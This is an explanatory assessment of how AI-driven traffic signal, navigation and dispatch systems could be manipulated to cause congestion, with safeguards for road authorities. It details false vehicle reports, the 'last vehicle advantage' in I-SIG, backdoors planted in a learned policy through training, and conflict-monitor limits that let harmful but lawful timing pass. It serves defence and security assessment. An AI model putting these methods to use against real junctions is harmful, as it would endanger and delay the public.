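# Manipulating AI traffic management to cause congestion: assessment and safeguards

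## How automated traffic control works and how queues become gridlock

Automated traffic management uses computers to decide how vehicles share a road network. It takes three main forms. Signal control decides which roads into a junction get a green light and for how long. Navigation services, such as phone route planners, estimate the travel time on each road and recommend the quickest route. Taxi, ride-hailing, delivery and driverless-car companies use dispatch systems to assign vehicles to requests and decide where idle vehicles wait.

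Signals set how much traffic can pass through a junction, while navigation and dispatch influence how much arrives there. A queue grows whenever more traffic arrives than the junction can pass, whether because of a busy evening, a badly chosen setting or deliberately false data. All three kinds of system rely on measurements and can make bad decisions when those measurements are false. Signals need the longest explanation because they have to clear the traffic that navigation and dispatch send to the junction.

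### From fixed timing to learned controllers

An approach is a road leading into a junction. A phase is a set of movements that get green together, such as both directions of the main road going straight ahead. A cycle is one full round of the phases, and an approach's green share is the fraction of time it has green. Phases are separated by a yellow light and usually a short period of red on every side, which lets the junction clear. Neither of two crossing approaches has green during that time, so their green shares always add up to less than one, and giving one road more green usually means giving another less.

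The simplest way to divide the time is a fixed-time plan, which ignores current traffic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers draw up such plans from historical counts and schedule them by time of day and day of the week. A fixed-time plan cannot respond to a crash or a football match, but it also cannot respond to a false live count, which makes it useful as a fallback.

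Vehicle-actuated control adds detectors, traditionally wire loops under the road surface that detect the metal above them. The controller holds the light green while vehicles keep coming and ends the green when a gap appears or when it reaches its maximum length. Engineers write these rules by hand. Broadly, adaptive signal control is any timing that changes with measured traffic, and actuated control is its most basic form. Most engineers use "adaptive" only for systems that recalculate the timings themselves, often for many junctions at once.

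SCOOT, which Britain's Transport Research Laboratory developed around 1979, is the classic example. It adjusts the split (how green time is divided among phases), the cycle length, and the offset (the lag between green at one junction and green at the next). A good offset lets a group of vehicles pass several junctions without stopping. PIARC's *Urban Traffic Control*, a guide from the world road association, explains that SCOOT has detectors mid-block on every significant link and uses their data to build a profile of how flow varies over the cycle. From that profile, it estimates the queue at the stop line, so the estimate is based on vehicles that passed a point some way upstream.

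SCATS, developed in Sydney, places its detectors at the signals instead. The roadside cabinet extends, shortens or skips phases, while a regional computer sets targets for cycle length, splits and offsets. SCATS runs at more than 63,000 junctions worldwide. Surtrac, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University first tried at nine Pittsburgh junctions in 2012, treats traffic control as a scheduling problem: groups of approaching vehicles are jobs, the junction is a machine that can do one job at a time, and each controller keeps recomputing the best order. Each controller also sends its expected outflow to the junctions downstream so that they can plan for arriving traffic. A wrong count at one junction can therefore enter the next junction's plans.

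A learned controller dispenses with the hand-written rule. Its policy, the rule that turns what the controller observes into an action, comes out of training, usually by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Kwesiga and colleagues set out a version close to real signal hardware:

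1. The controller receives the number of vehicles in each lane of each approach, and how long any current green has lasted.
2. It picks the next pair of compatible phases from eight permitted pairs. A filter removes any pair that the junction could not lawfully show at that moment, given minimum greens and clearance times.
3. The signals run that choice until the next moment at which a change is possible.
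4. The controller receives a reward, and the loop starts again.

The reward is the negative of the total delay for vehicles on the approaches, with each vehicle's delay divided by 300 seconds, the longest delay the researchers expected. Ten vehicles with 30 seconds of delay each therefore give a reward of −1. Delay means actual travel time minus the time the trip would take on an empty road. Security experiments more often report average waiting time, which is the mean time vehicles spend stopped. Future rewards count only slightly less, by a factor of 0.99 per decision, so the policy can earn a higher total reward by allowing a small delay now if that prevents a larger one soon after.

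Training uses two neural networks. One chooses signal phases, and the other predicts how much reward will follow from a given state of the junction. When a choice turns out better than predicted, training makes that choice more likely, but limits how much any single update can change the policy. Training takes thousands of episodes and would cause unacceptable congestion on real streets, so it is done in a traffic simulator.

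In the simulator, the program that computes the reward has access to every vehicle's true delay, but the policy receives only lane counts and signal timings. On a real street, those counts would come from cameras or connected vehicles. The policy has no independent way to check them against the actual number of cars, so false reports can mislead it.

In a simulated test by Kwesiga and colleagues, a learned controller cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the movement, compared with a well-tuned actuated controller. This is a harder benchmark than the fixed-time plans used in many earlier studies, since actuated control is the prevailing practice. But the junction was hypothetical, had no right turns, and used the simulator's default driving behaviour. A controller trained on one pattern of trips also coped with similar patterns but performed worse when the pattern changed substantially.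 Training on varied patterns largely fixed this problem for the patterns tested.

### What runs on streets

Vendors and city authorities use "AI" to describe quite different systems. For anyone assessing a system, the label matters less than how directly its data affect the lights and whether the rule linking the two was learned through training.

Google's Green Light has the least direct control over traffic signals of the systems described here. Google Research's *Green Light* describes a service that infers a junction's existing timings from Google Maps driving data, models how traffic stops and starts there, and recommends changes, which city engineers accept or reject. Based on early data, Google claims the service could reduce stops by up to 30 per cent. When Vancouver joined in July 2026, the city said that the recommendations would be advisory only and that Google would have no connection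 to its signal systems, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026). The article puts the number of participating cities at about 20. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* reports that the programme had reached 114 junctions in Boston. False driving data could still produce a bad recommendation, but an engineer would have to accept it, and it would change a timing plan rather than the next green signal.

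In the Tees Valley, in north-east England, two separate systems act without that step. The first is FUSION, which the manufacturer Yunex Traffic developed with Transport for London (TfL). TfL describes it as an adaptive control optimiser that can replace SCOOT, and Tees Valley Combined Authority's *Cutting-Edge Technology Set To Slash Wait Times And Boost Bus Reliability* (2025) calls it "AI-powered". By May 2026 it was operating across 57 co-ordinated sites and 196 traffic signals, and Tees Valley Combined Authority's *More Than Six Months Of Waits Slashed On Tees Valley Roads* (2026) claims that it saved 5,000 travel hours in a year at six monitored sites. One site accounts for 2,780 of those hours, so the total is a poor guide to the gain at a typical site.

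The second Tees Valley system is a digital twin, a running simulation of the road network supplied by the software company Aimsun. ITS New Zealand's *Tees Valley Digital Twin* explains that it uses machine learning to predict conditions up to an hour ahead. According to Aimsun's *Award-winning Digital Twin Cuts Delays and Improves Bus Reliability for Tees Valley* (2025), it is the first such system in the UK to connect directly to street signals across a whole region, and it detects disruptions and applies a "proven" response without human involvement. Aimsun claims that trials over the summer months cut delay for all traffic by nearly 14 per cent. If a false reading resembled a disruption, no engineer would check it before the system changed the signals.

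NoTraffic, an Israeli-founded company that sells mainly in the United States and Canada, also controls signals directly. NoTraffic's *Optimization Mode* (2026) describes video and radar sensors, a roadside unit that evaluates many possible futures up to 120 seconds ahead, and messages sent along a corridor about approaching groups of vehicles. The company claims 24 per cent cuts in commuting time in Tucson and in overall delay on a corridor in Oklahoma City, but these figures come from a sales leaflet that gives no comparison periods. Globes' *NoTraffic* reports that the company runs the lights in 10 per cent of all North American cities, whereas Ynetnews' *NoTraffic raises $90 million Series C to expand AI traffic platform* says the company expected one in ten traffic agencies to be using its system by mid-2026. The agency figure is the safer one to use, because it would include an agency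 with the system at only five junctions.

These accounts describe forecasting, simulation and optimisation, and none mentions reinforcement learning. Publicity material can leave a lot out, so an assessor should ask the supplier in writing whether the controller uses reinforcement learning. A controller that searches through predicted futures can fail in different ways from one that applies a trained policy.

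Reinforcement learning has controlled real traffic signals, though the evidence is older. VivaCity, a British sensor company, reported in about 2021 that its learned controller was running five junctions in Greater Manchester at once, for long periods without constant human monitoring. The controller trained in a simulation calibrated with sensor data, then acted on live data from the same sensors, according to Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*. VivaCity claimed that it cut journey times through a junction by an average of 23 per cent. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local public programme that took part in later trials, attributes that figure to one junction in Salford. In Cambridge, the controller was compared with a freshly recalibrated version of MOVA, a British actuated system for single junctions. There, the company's chief executive claimed only similar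 journey times for motor traffic, and said the gain was better detection of pedestrians and cyclists. That result would make sense if part of the earlier improvement came from replacing a poorly tuned system. These trials show that a learned controller can run a real junction, but not that one is doing so in 2026.

The best-documented live use of reinforcement learning in traffic management sets speed limits, not signals. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 controllers that have operated along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville since March 2024. Every 30 seconds, each controller picks a limit between 30 and 70 miles per hour based on nearby radar readings of speed and occupancy and the limit chosen by its downstream neighbour. All 67 share one policy, which the researchers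 trained in simulation with eight controllers on a seven-mile stretch. The policy's choices took effect up to 98 per cent of the time, and hand-written safety guards overrode the rest. Sharing a policy makes a large system practical to build, but it also puts any flaw in that policy at all 67 locations.

*Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this approach to signal control remains mostly untested in complex, coordinated field conditions, and Kwesiga and colleagues still listed obstacles to deployment a year later. Experiments on learned signal controllers therefore mostly concern a technology that cities may buy, but the systems already on the street also depend on measured traffic.

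### Capacity, spillback and gridlock

The capacity of a lane at a signal is the number of vehicles it can pass in an hour. It equals the rate at which a waiting queue moves off during green, multiplied by the share of time the signal is green. A lane that discharges 1,800 vehicles per hour of green, or one every two seconds, can serve 1,800 × 0.40 = 720 vehicles an hour if its signal is green 40% of the time. If 600 an hour arrive, each green clears the queue that built up during the red.

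If the green share falls to 0.28, capacity drops to 504 vehicles an hour while 600 still arrive, so the queue grows by 96 vehicles an hour. If each queuing vehicle takes up 7 metres, a 200-metre lane holds about 28 of them and fills in about 18 minutes. On a 90-second cycle, the change shortens the green by roughly 11 seconds. A driver would probably notice nothing strange about the light, only that it took two or three greens to get through.

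If the green share falls below one third (600 ÷ 1,800), the queue keeps growing for as long as demand stays at this level. A smaller loss of green makes people wait longer but leaves the queue stable. A quiet junction can therefore lose much more green than one near capacity before its queues start to grow. Recovery also depends on spare capacity. Once the green share returns to 0.40, the lane can serve 120 more vehicles an hour than arrive, and the full queue clears in about 14 minutes. If 700 vehicles arrived each hour instead of 600, the margin would be only 20, and the same queue would take almost an hour and a half to clear.

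The 18-minute figure is approximate and assumes steady conditions. It is based only on the vehicles left over at the end of each green. On a 90-second cycle, about 11 more vehicles gather during each red, so the queue would first reach the junction behind it after about 11 minutes.

Spillback occurs when a queue fills its road and blocks the junction behind it. Until then, the harm stays on one road. Afterwards, vehicles at the upstream junction waiting to enter the full road cannot move on green. They block everyone behind them in the same lane, including drivers going elsewhere, and if a driver edges into the middle of the junction and gets stuck, cross traffic stops too. The upstream junction loses capacity even though its signal timings have not changed. The calculation above no longer works for this junction, because a lane with a blocked exit passes far fewer than 1,800 vehicles per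 hour of green.

Gridlock occurs when spillback forms a closed loop. For example, traffic might circulate clockwise on four one-way streets around a city block, with a queue on each street. The vehicles at the front of each queue cannot advance because the tail of the next queue fills the space they need. A green light at any of the four corners then lets almost no vehicles through, so better timing alone cannot clear the jam. Some vehicles have to leave the loop by another route, or police have to hold back new arrivals until gaps open. An ordinary long queue, by contrast, clears by itself once capacity exceeds demand again.

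A signal controller can work as designed and still move congestion to the next junction instead of removing it. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), which describes a controller trained for a single junction, acknowledges that faster discharge there can increase the pressure of arriving traffic at the next. The official in charge of technology for Israel's national road company, which has installed about 170 camera-based adaptive signals, says in Globes' *The solution for Israel's jammed roads* that saving a driver 30 seconds at one junction achieves nothing if the driver loses them at the next. A reward that counts only delay on a junction's own approaches omits the queue that its traffic causes downstream.

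### What a conflict monitor prevents

A conflict monitor is separate hardware in the roadside cabinet that stops a signal from showing green to crossing streams of traffic at the same time. It compares the controller's outputs with a stored list of permitted light combinations. If the controller tries to give green to northbound and eastbound traffic together, the monitor cuts the controller off and, in the usual American arrangement, sets every approach to flashing red. It does this whether the cause is a wiring fault, a software error or an intruder, because it works independently of the controller's program. This is the main reason manipulating a controller's inputs is much more likely to cause delay than a collision between two streams that both have green.

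The monitor offers no such protection against congestion, because nothing in the example above breaks its rules. A green share of 0.28 uses only permitted displays in a permitted order. The monitor doesn't count waiting vehicles or check how long a road has waited, so a signal that gives a busy approach too little green all afternoon passes its check every second. The filter in the controller of Kwesiga and colleagues has the same limit, since it removes unlawful phases but not wasteful ones. Protection against lawful but harmful timing has to come from other safeguards, such as a guaranteed minimum green for each approach or a fixed-time plan to fall back on. Tripping the monitor can also slow traffic, because drivers stop and take turns at a flashing red, and a busy junction usually passes fewer vehicles that way than under working signals.

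## List the inputs the system trusts and who could falsify them

A threat model is a written account of how someone could deliberately make a system fail, who might do it, and how the owner would notice. For a traffic system, it is easiest to work backwards from a decision, such as how long the main road's light stays green or which taxi goes where. The owner lists every piece of data that can change that decision, then records who can create or alter the value the system receives and what independent source could contradict it.

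Two cameras that send their pictures through the same roadside computer are less independent than they may appear, because someone who takes over that computer can falsify both feeds. A camera and a wire loop with separate connections are harder to falsify together, but this helps only if the system compares their counts.

The list should also include data from outside the owner's organisation. Georgia's transport department and Georgia Tech began a mapping project in December 2025. *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection* (gHale, 2026) reports that it covers components connected from city and county systems as well as the state's own. The two organisations are also studying critical activities more closely, such as moving the gates on reversible lanes, and using a simulated copy of the network to help them recognise abnormal behaviour.

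### What goes on the list

A review of the inputs at a junction with connected vehicles covers the signal controller, the road detectors, the roadside unit that receives vehicle reports, and the units inside the vehicles.

An attacker normally has to reach the cable or the roadside cabinet to falsify readings from a loop wired straight into the cabinet. A wireless detector with no check on who is sending can be open to anyone within radio range. Cesar Cerrudo of the security company IOActive (2014) warned that flaws he had found in traffic-control devices could make some lights stay green or red for the wrong length of time. *Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) reports that he had gained full control of a wireless in-road detector, and that some of the vulnerable sensors sit under the road surface, where the owner cannot reach them to update their software. Comparing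 a detector's count with a camera or a second detector further upstream can reveal that the count is false.

Cameras are a common input. The Flemish roads agency manages 1,750 signalled junctions, and many of them use optical, thermal or infrared cameras to recognise queues and waiting pedestrians, according to RingTV's *Agentschap Wegen en Verkeer test camera's met AI in Halle*. Anyone with access to the camera's network or software could alter its counts, and someone without that access could still distort them by blocking its view. A loop or radar unit can provide a separate reading to check against the camera's.

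A vehicle report is a message sent from a vehicle to roadside equipment, giving the vehicle's position and speed. The vehicle's owner physically controls the unit that sends it. A fabricated vehicle, which security papers call a Sybil identity, exists only in false reports. A digital signature can show that a registered unit sent the message, but not that a vehicle is at the reported position. To check the position, the controller needs a detector or camera covering the same stretch of road.

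Navigation companies estimate speeds from their users' phones, so anyone with a phone can contribute a little to the estimate. Services such as Google's Green Light can bring the same kind of data to traffic signals. The best check on this data is usually the road authority's own traffic counts, but these belong to a different organisation, so someone has to arrange the comparison in advance. Dispatch systems rely on orders, which anyone with an account can place. A payment or the customer's phone location can support an order, but the strongest evidence that it was false is a driver arriving and finding nobody there.

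Training data are the easiest input to overlook because they are not in use when the congestion happens. The people who can alter them include those who counted the traffic, those who calibrated the simulator, and the supplier's staff. If the supplier retrains the controller on live data, anyone who can falsify a live input can also influence the next version. The owner can check for tampering with counts and test cases that the supplier has never handled.

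The system also trusts priority requests. In many places, ambulances and buses can request a green light, and the signal controller usually gives that request more weight than any vehicle count.

### Four routes to congestion

False inputs are the route of attack most specific to adaptive and learned systems. In what security researchers call false data injection, someone feeds the system fabricated measurements so that it makes wrong decisions, even though the equipment and the policy work exactly as designed.

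An attacker could change the policy, the rule that acts on the measurements, without falsifying the measurements. They might replace the stored policy, corrupt an update or interfere with training. Interfering with training can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input pattern. A controller with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave later.

An intruder who takes over the equipment commands the signal controller or central computer directly, so a good control policy and accurate traffic counts offer no protection.

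False demand means requesting a service that nobody needs, as when attackers used fake orders to send dozens of Moscow taxis to one address in 2022. It resembles a false input but needs a different defence. An operator can use a second sensor to detect a false count of 20 cars on an empty road, but road sensors can't detect a fake order. The operator has to check who is making requests and limit how much each person can request.

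Real incidents may combine routes. Someone who breaks into a roadside computer and uses it to alter lane counts has taken over equipment to create false inputs. The threat model should record both routes, because blocking either would stop the attack.

### Describe the attacker before judging the attack

"A hacker" is too vague to assess. A useful description states the person's access, knowledge, budget and aim.

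The list of who can write to each input shows what access each person or company has. A maintenance contractor can reach the cabinet, a supplier can send an update, and a passing driver can send only data from a vehicle or phone.

Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has the controller's internal parameters and black-box if not. An employee of the supplier might have those parameters. An outsider normally would not, but can watch from the pavement how the lights respond. Knowledge of traffic may matter just as much, because a quiet junction has spare green time and attacking it may achieve nothing.

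Many published attacks also assume powers that no outsider has. In a simulation, a researcher can change any number the controller receives, but a realizable attack is limited to changes an outsider could make in practice. Suppose 12 real cars are waiting in a lane. Someone who sends false vehicle reports can make the total look like 20, but cannot make it look like 4, because the real cars continue to report themselves. The attacker can therefore take green time from the main road only by making another approach look busier. Someone who controls the detector could push the count either way. Before accepting a published delay figure, an assessor should check which changes the experiment allowed and whether anyone on the list could make them.

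An attacker's budget covers money, devices, accounts, time and willingness to risk being caught. People tend to overlook time. Queues take minutes to build, so a single false report would do almost nothing and the attacker would have to keep the deception going.

An attacker may want to disrupt traffic or to get green lights for their own car. Ghena and colleagues treat these as separate attacks, and an assessor should too. A driver who wants green lights needs a few seconds at each junction and delays cross traffic as a side effect, while causing a jam requires withholding green for many cycles at a busy hour. Proof that someone can turn one light green is therefore weak evidence that they could jam a district. The driver's motive is much more common, so attempts to get green lights are probably more likely.

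### How likely is an attack?

*AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell et al., 2020) was an early statement of the worry about AI in particular. It reports on a two-day workshop in February 2019, organised with University College London's Dawes Centre for Future Crime, at which 31 people from universities, companies and public bodies, including police and defence, considered crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. "Disrupting AI-controlled systems" was among the six crimes of greatest concern out of 18. Delegates imagined it causing widespread power failures, traffic gridlock and a breakdown of food logistics.

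To rank the crimes, small groups sorted them on a bell-shaped grid, separately for harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat. The grid's shape pushed most crimes towards the middle. The organisers scored its columns from −3 to +3, averaged the scores across groups and put the four ratings on a common scale. They then added harm to profit, and achievability to difficulty of defeat, and ranked each crime by the lower of the two sums. Disruption of AI systems scored high on harm, profit and difficulty of defeat, but lower on achievability, because such attacks typically require detailed knowledge of the system or access to it. A crime that is hard to commit can still rank high if it is also hard to stop, because the formula adds achievability to difficulty of defeat.

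We can infer little from this about the chance of an attack on any particular junction. The delegates rated a broad category in which gridlock was one example, and Caldwell and colleagues call the results speculative. The reasoning behind the scores is more useful than the rank, though it needs checking too. For instance, delegates thought that poisoning training data would be hard because trusted data sources are difficult to change and many people scrutinise them. That may hold for a famous public dataset, but it is less convincing for traffic counts that one contractor prepared for one city.

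Access was easier than the delegates assumed in at least one place. Ghena and colleagues, working with the permission of a Michigan road agency that ran just under 100 signals, found that the agency's radio links were unencrypted and its devices still had their factory-set login details. An intruder could send commands to any junction from one point on the network. The team ran its field tests at a single T-junction, where it changed the lights on command. MIT Technology Review's *Researchers Hack Into Michigan's Traffic Lights* (2014) reported that the team had hacked into nearly 100 lights, but that is the number that could be reached through the network.

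The researchers argued that an intruder could cause significant congestion by mistiming signals across a city, and that this would be much harder to notice than turning every light red. They did not create a jam or measure delay. They cited a Boston estimate that retiming 60 junctions could save $1.2 million a year. Undoing such work might cost a city a similar amount, although an attacker could choose timings worse than the old ones. The conflict monitor would catch yellows that were too short, but not short greens or red on every approach. An intruder could also trip monitors remotely, and because someone has to reset each one at the roadside, signals could fail faster than crews could restore them.

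When the team reported the flaws, the controller's manufacturer replied that it had followed an industry standard "which does not include security". The US Federal Highway Administration alerted state transport departments in its *Cyber Security Advisory* (August 2014) and pointed them to known ways of protecting the links between control centres and roadside equipment. The study is 12 years old and covers one agency, so it cannot show how many networks still have these flaws.

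In August 2006, during a labour dispute in Los Angeles, two of the city's traffic engineers interfered with the signals at four busy junctions. Restoring normal operation took about four days, and both men later pleaded guilty. They had the combination of access and knowledge of the system and streets that the workshop's delegates thought difficult to obtain, so they did not have to deceive a sensor or understand a learned policy.

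In October 2024 the security researcher Alwin Peppels disclosed a weakness in the radio system that Dutch ambulances and buses use to send priority requests for a green light. An attacker could change tens of thousands of lights from several kilometres away, according to NL Times' *Tens of thousands of Dutch traffic lights vulnerable to hackers* (2024). This is closer to false demand than to a takeover, because the signal responds to a type of request it is designed to accept. Peppels turned a light from red to green, and the published accounts describe no resulting congestion.

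Repair is slow because it requires new hardware. DutchNews.nl's *Ready, steady, hack* (2024) says newer types of signal are unaffected. The vulnerable receivers are often in separate boxes, so crews can replace them without dismantling the lights, according to heise online's *Netherlands likely to replace tens of thousands of traffic lights by 2030*. Even so, in October 2024 the road authorities expected the work to take until at least 2030. On that schedule, some vulnerable receivers are probably still in service in late 2026, so anyone assessing a Dutch junction should ask whether its receiver has been replaced.

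None of this gives a yearly probability of manipulation per junction. In these cases, outsiders found ways into the systems, but people who already had access caused the one real traffic jam.

### Does an intruder need the AI?

Someone who controls the signal equipment can shorten a green light directly, so they usually have no need to mislead a learned policy into doing it, which would be slower and less certain. Securing the cabinets, accounts and network links therefore comes first, whether or not the controller is learned. An expensive study of adversarial inputs is a poor use of money while the equipment still has its factory login details.

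An attacker can influence the lights without breaking in by sending false inputs. Locking the cabinet doesn't prevent this, because a system that serves connected vehicles has to accept messages from strangers. One example is a Dutch app that tells a signal when a cyclist is approaching. DutchNews.nl's *Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app* (2020) reported that ten councils had installed the system and that security experts had shown it could be hacked. The article also described plans to regulate traffic at some 1,200 crossroads over the internet. Zolder's *Hacking the traffic light of the future*, the researchers' own account, notes that signals had detected vehicles with loops and short-range radio for decades. With an internet connection, an attacker may not need to be near the junction.

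False inputs may also be harder to trace. The controller's log would show a sensible response to a busy side road, with no unauthorised login or changed setting. Where many junctions share one policy, a deception that works at one may work at others.

Falsifying inputs gives an attacker less control than logging in to the system would. The false data have to continue for many signal cycles, the controller may not respond as the attacker hopes, and a maximum green time or a switch to a fixed-time plan can limit the effect. Someone who already has a login therefore has good reason not to use this method, but it may be the only one left to an outsider facing well-protected equipment.

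### A filled-in example

Mill Cross is an invented junction where a learned controller divides green time between a main road that runs close to capacity at rush hour and a side road from a retail park. Wired loops detect traffic on the main road, and a camera detects it on the side road. The controller also accepts vehicle reports and priority requests. The supplier retrains the policy once a year. The level of concern for each input depends on how many people could interfere with it, how much green time they could shift, and whether anything would contradict the false data.

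| Input or setting | Who can write to it | What could contradict it | Route | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing settings | City engineers, the maintenance contractor, anyone using their accounts | Green times measured by a separate device | Takeover of equipment | High: direct control, with no need to deceive the policy |
| Side-road camera | The camera supplier, anyone who enters its network | Nothing at present, as the side road has no loop | False inputs | High: an invented queue could take green from the main road all evening |
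| Vehicle reports | Owners of equipped vehicles, anyone who controls a vehicle's unit | Main-road loops, side-road camera | False inputs (additions only) | Medium: open to outsiders, but the city could compare counts |
| Priority requests | Bus and ambulance units, anyone able to imitate one | The fleet operators' records of vehicle positions | False demand | Medium: the likeliest aim is a green for oneself, but repeated requests would delay others |
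| Policy and updates | The supplier's staff, anyone using their accounts | An approved copy held by the city | Tampering with the policy | Medium: few people have access, but a bad update would last for months |
| Training counts | The survey contractor, the supplier | The city's own counts, kept separately | Tampering with the policy | Medium: nobody currently rechecks the contractor's figures |
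| Phone locations used by route planners | Any phone user | City traffic counts, if shared | False inputs | Low to medium: could divert real cars here, but only if drivers follow the advice |
| Main-road loops | Maintenance crews, anyone who opens the cabinet | Vehicle reports, in part | False inputs | Low: requires a visit to the roadside |
| Taxi orders at the retail park | Any account holder | Payment, a passenger at the pick-up point | False demand | Low: the taxi company limits orders per account |

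## Test signal control against false vehicle reports

A junction that uses vehicle reports to control its signals cannot verify the reported positions and speeds from the messages alone. Since 2018, researchers have fed false reports to simulated junctions, first under a hand-written adaptive system and later under learned controllers. Their results can help an owner decide whether to spend money on securing the reports or on changing the control policy that uses them.

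### How one late vehicle can distort a whole plan

I-SIG (Intelligent Traffic Signal System) is an adaptive system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. Engineers wrote its control rule by hand. They had already tried the system at real junctions in Arizona and California by 2018, when Chen, Yin and colleagues published a detailed security analysis of it in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*.

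The researchers favoured the defender by assuming that nobody could break into the roadside equipment and that every message carried a valid digital signature. The attacker controlled one vehicle, perhaps parked at a petrol station beside the junction, and could lie only about that vehicle's position and speed.

I-SIG converts vehicle reports into a table of how many vehicles will arrive for each phase at each second. It then searches for the order and length of green lights that would cause the least total delay. The table usually covers more than 100 vehicles, so one false report should make little difference.

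To find the worst case, the researchers took 873 snapshots of traffic at a simulated junction with medium demand. For each snapshot, they tried every combination of arrival time and phase that a false report could claim (just over 1,000) and kept the most harmful one. This single worst-case false vehicle increased total delay in 99.9 per cent of snapshots, by 68.1 per cent on average.

The cause was that I-SIG planned only two stages ahead by default, so each phase had only one green in the plan. A stage is a group of phases that I-SIG plans together, either those for the main street or those for the cross street. I-SIG also first found the plans that left the fewest vehicles unserved, then chose the one with the least delay from among them.

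Suppose the main road's queue would clear in 25 seconds, but a false report adds a vehicle 20 seconds behind the rest. The program ranks any plan that includes this vehicle above every plan that leaves it out, so it holds the green for 45 seconds. If 30 vehicles are waiting on the cross street, each waits 20 seconds longer, for a total of 600 vehicle-seconds. Making the late vehicle wait for the next green might have added 50 vehicle-seconds of delay. Chen and colleagues call this the "last vehicle advantage".

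When the program plans four or more stages, each phase gets a second green and the late vehicle can wait for it. With five stages, one false vehicle raised delay by only 11.5 per cent. Most of that increase came from opening a phase that no real vehicle needed or holding a green for a few extra seconds.

The developers limited planning to two stages because the program has to finish its calculation within the minimum green, usually five to seven seconds. Planning three stages took more than three seconds on the roadside computer, which they considered too risky. Without false reports, two-stage planning caused only 6.5 per cent more delay than five-stage planning, so ordinary performance tests would have given them little reason to worry about the setting.

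Chen and colleagues conclude that one attacking vehicle could leave traffic 23.4 per cent worse off than if the city had never installed I-SIG. The arithmetic is right. If drivers would lose 100 hours without I-SIG, the 26.6 per cent saving that the researchers cite from earlier tests reduces this to 73.4 hours, and a 68.1 per cent increase raises it to 123.4. But the 23.4 per cent figure combines the benefit from one set of tests with the effect of the worst false report for each snapshot in another, and nobody measured it at a junction.

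### Partial adoption changes the result

For many years, most vehicles on the road will not send reports. When fewer than 95 per cent do, I-SIG estimates where the others are. It assumes that the queue ends at the most distant stopped vehicle that reports, and that other vehicles fill the lane in front of it. One false report can therefore add a whole queue of nonexistent vehicles to the estimate.

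Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a real junction, using an hour of traffic that they had filmed and counted. Throughout the hour, one vehicle sent false reports whenever I-SIG made a new plan. The table shows the increase in total delay compared with the same traffic without an attack.

| Vehicles that send reports | Two-stage planning (default) | Five-stage planning |
|---|---|---|
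| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Planning further ahead nearly removes the harm when every vehicle reports, but roughly triples it when only some do. When planning over five stages, the program may postpone some vehicles to a later green, and the next false report can postpone them again. In every five-stage run where only some vehicles reported, left-turning vehicles then overflowed their short lanes and blocked the traffic going straight ahead on at least one approach. In one run the blocking began after about 19 minutes. From then on, 22 per cent of vehicles on the worst approach needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

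A city that relied on the first row alone would buy faster roadside computers, switch to five stages and make its junctions more vulnerable for decades. The snapshots would not have revealed this risk either, because each one measured a single decision and missed the build-up. They showed a rise of only about 34 per cent for five-stage planning with partial adoption.

The attacker in these experiments knew how I-SIG worked. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, tested an attacker without that knowledge. This attacker recorded vehicle reports and signal timings, which the equipment broadcasts openly, and used them to train a substitute model to predict I-SIG's green signals. The model was close enough to I-SIG that using it to run the signals raised delay by only 1.5 per cent. Attacks planned with the model raised total delay by 19 per cent with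 one false vehicle at a time, and by 23 per cent with several.

Huang and colleagues say that this could cancel the whole benefit of I-SIG, but they put the maximum benefit at 16.33 per cent, not 26.6. On their figure, 100 hours of delay without I-SIG become about 84 with it, 99.6 under the smaller attack and 103 under the larger. Only the larger attack therefore makes delay longer than it would be without I-SIG, and only slightly. If the benefit is 26.6 per cent, delay under both attacks remains shorter than it would be without I-SIG. The 68.1 per cent attack makes delay longer than it would be without I-SIG on either figure.

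### Learned attackers and learned controllers

Later researchers also used reinforcement learning to train the attacker. *Reinforcement Learning based Cyberattack Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller* (Irfan, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) tested such an attacker against another hand-written rule, which gave the next green to the movement with the longest average waiting time. The attacker could add at most two fabricated vehicles at each simulation step and received a small penalty for doing so. Before the attack, the average waiting time was below 10 seconds for every movement. The attack increased it sharply, although the paper shows this in graphs and gives no overall percentage.

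Irfan and colleagues also fixed a common flaw in such experiments. In a simulator, a fabricated vehicle can stop at a red light and hold up the real cars behind it, which it couldn't do on an actual road. They therefore removed each fabricated vehicle once it braked harder than a set limit. An earlier attack model that they reproduced left these vehicles on the road and caused more waiting, but some of that waiting came from real cars stuck behind fabricated ones.

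The control rule used by Irfan and colleagues has a further weakness. It divides the total waiting time by the number of vehicles approaching, so a fabricated vehicle that is still moving lowers the average and makes the road look less urgent than it is. An attacker who can only add vehicles might therefore still take green time away from the road where the false vehicles appear. Irfan and colleagues do not separate this effect from others, but it follows from their formula. With a controller that counts vehicles, false additions can only make a road look busier.

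Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) had already studied attacks on learned controllers in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*. They simulated 493 vehicles on a road network based on Monaco, with 30 signalled junctions. Thirty of the vehicles worked together to save themselves time, and each could claim to be up to ten vehicles. The colluding vehicles learned through training when to exaggerate their numbers and when not to, so that they did not compete with one another for green lights.

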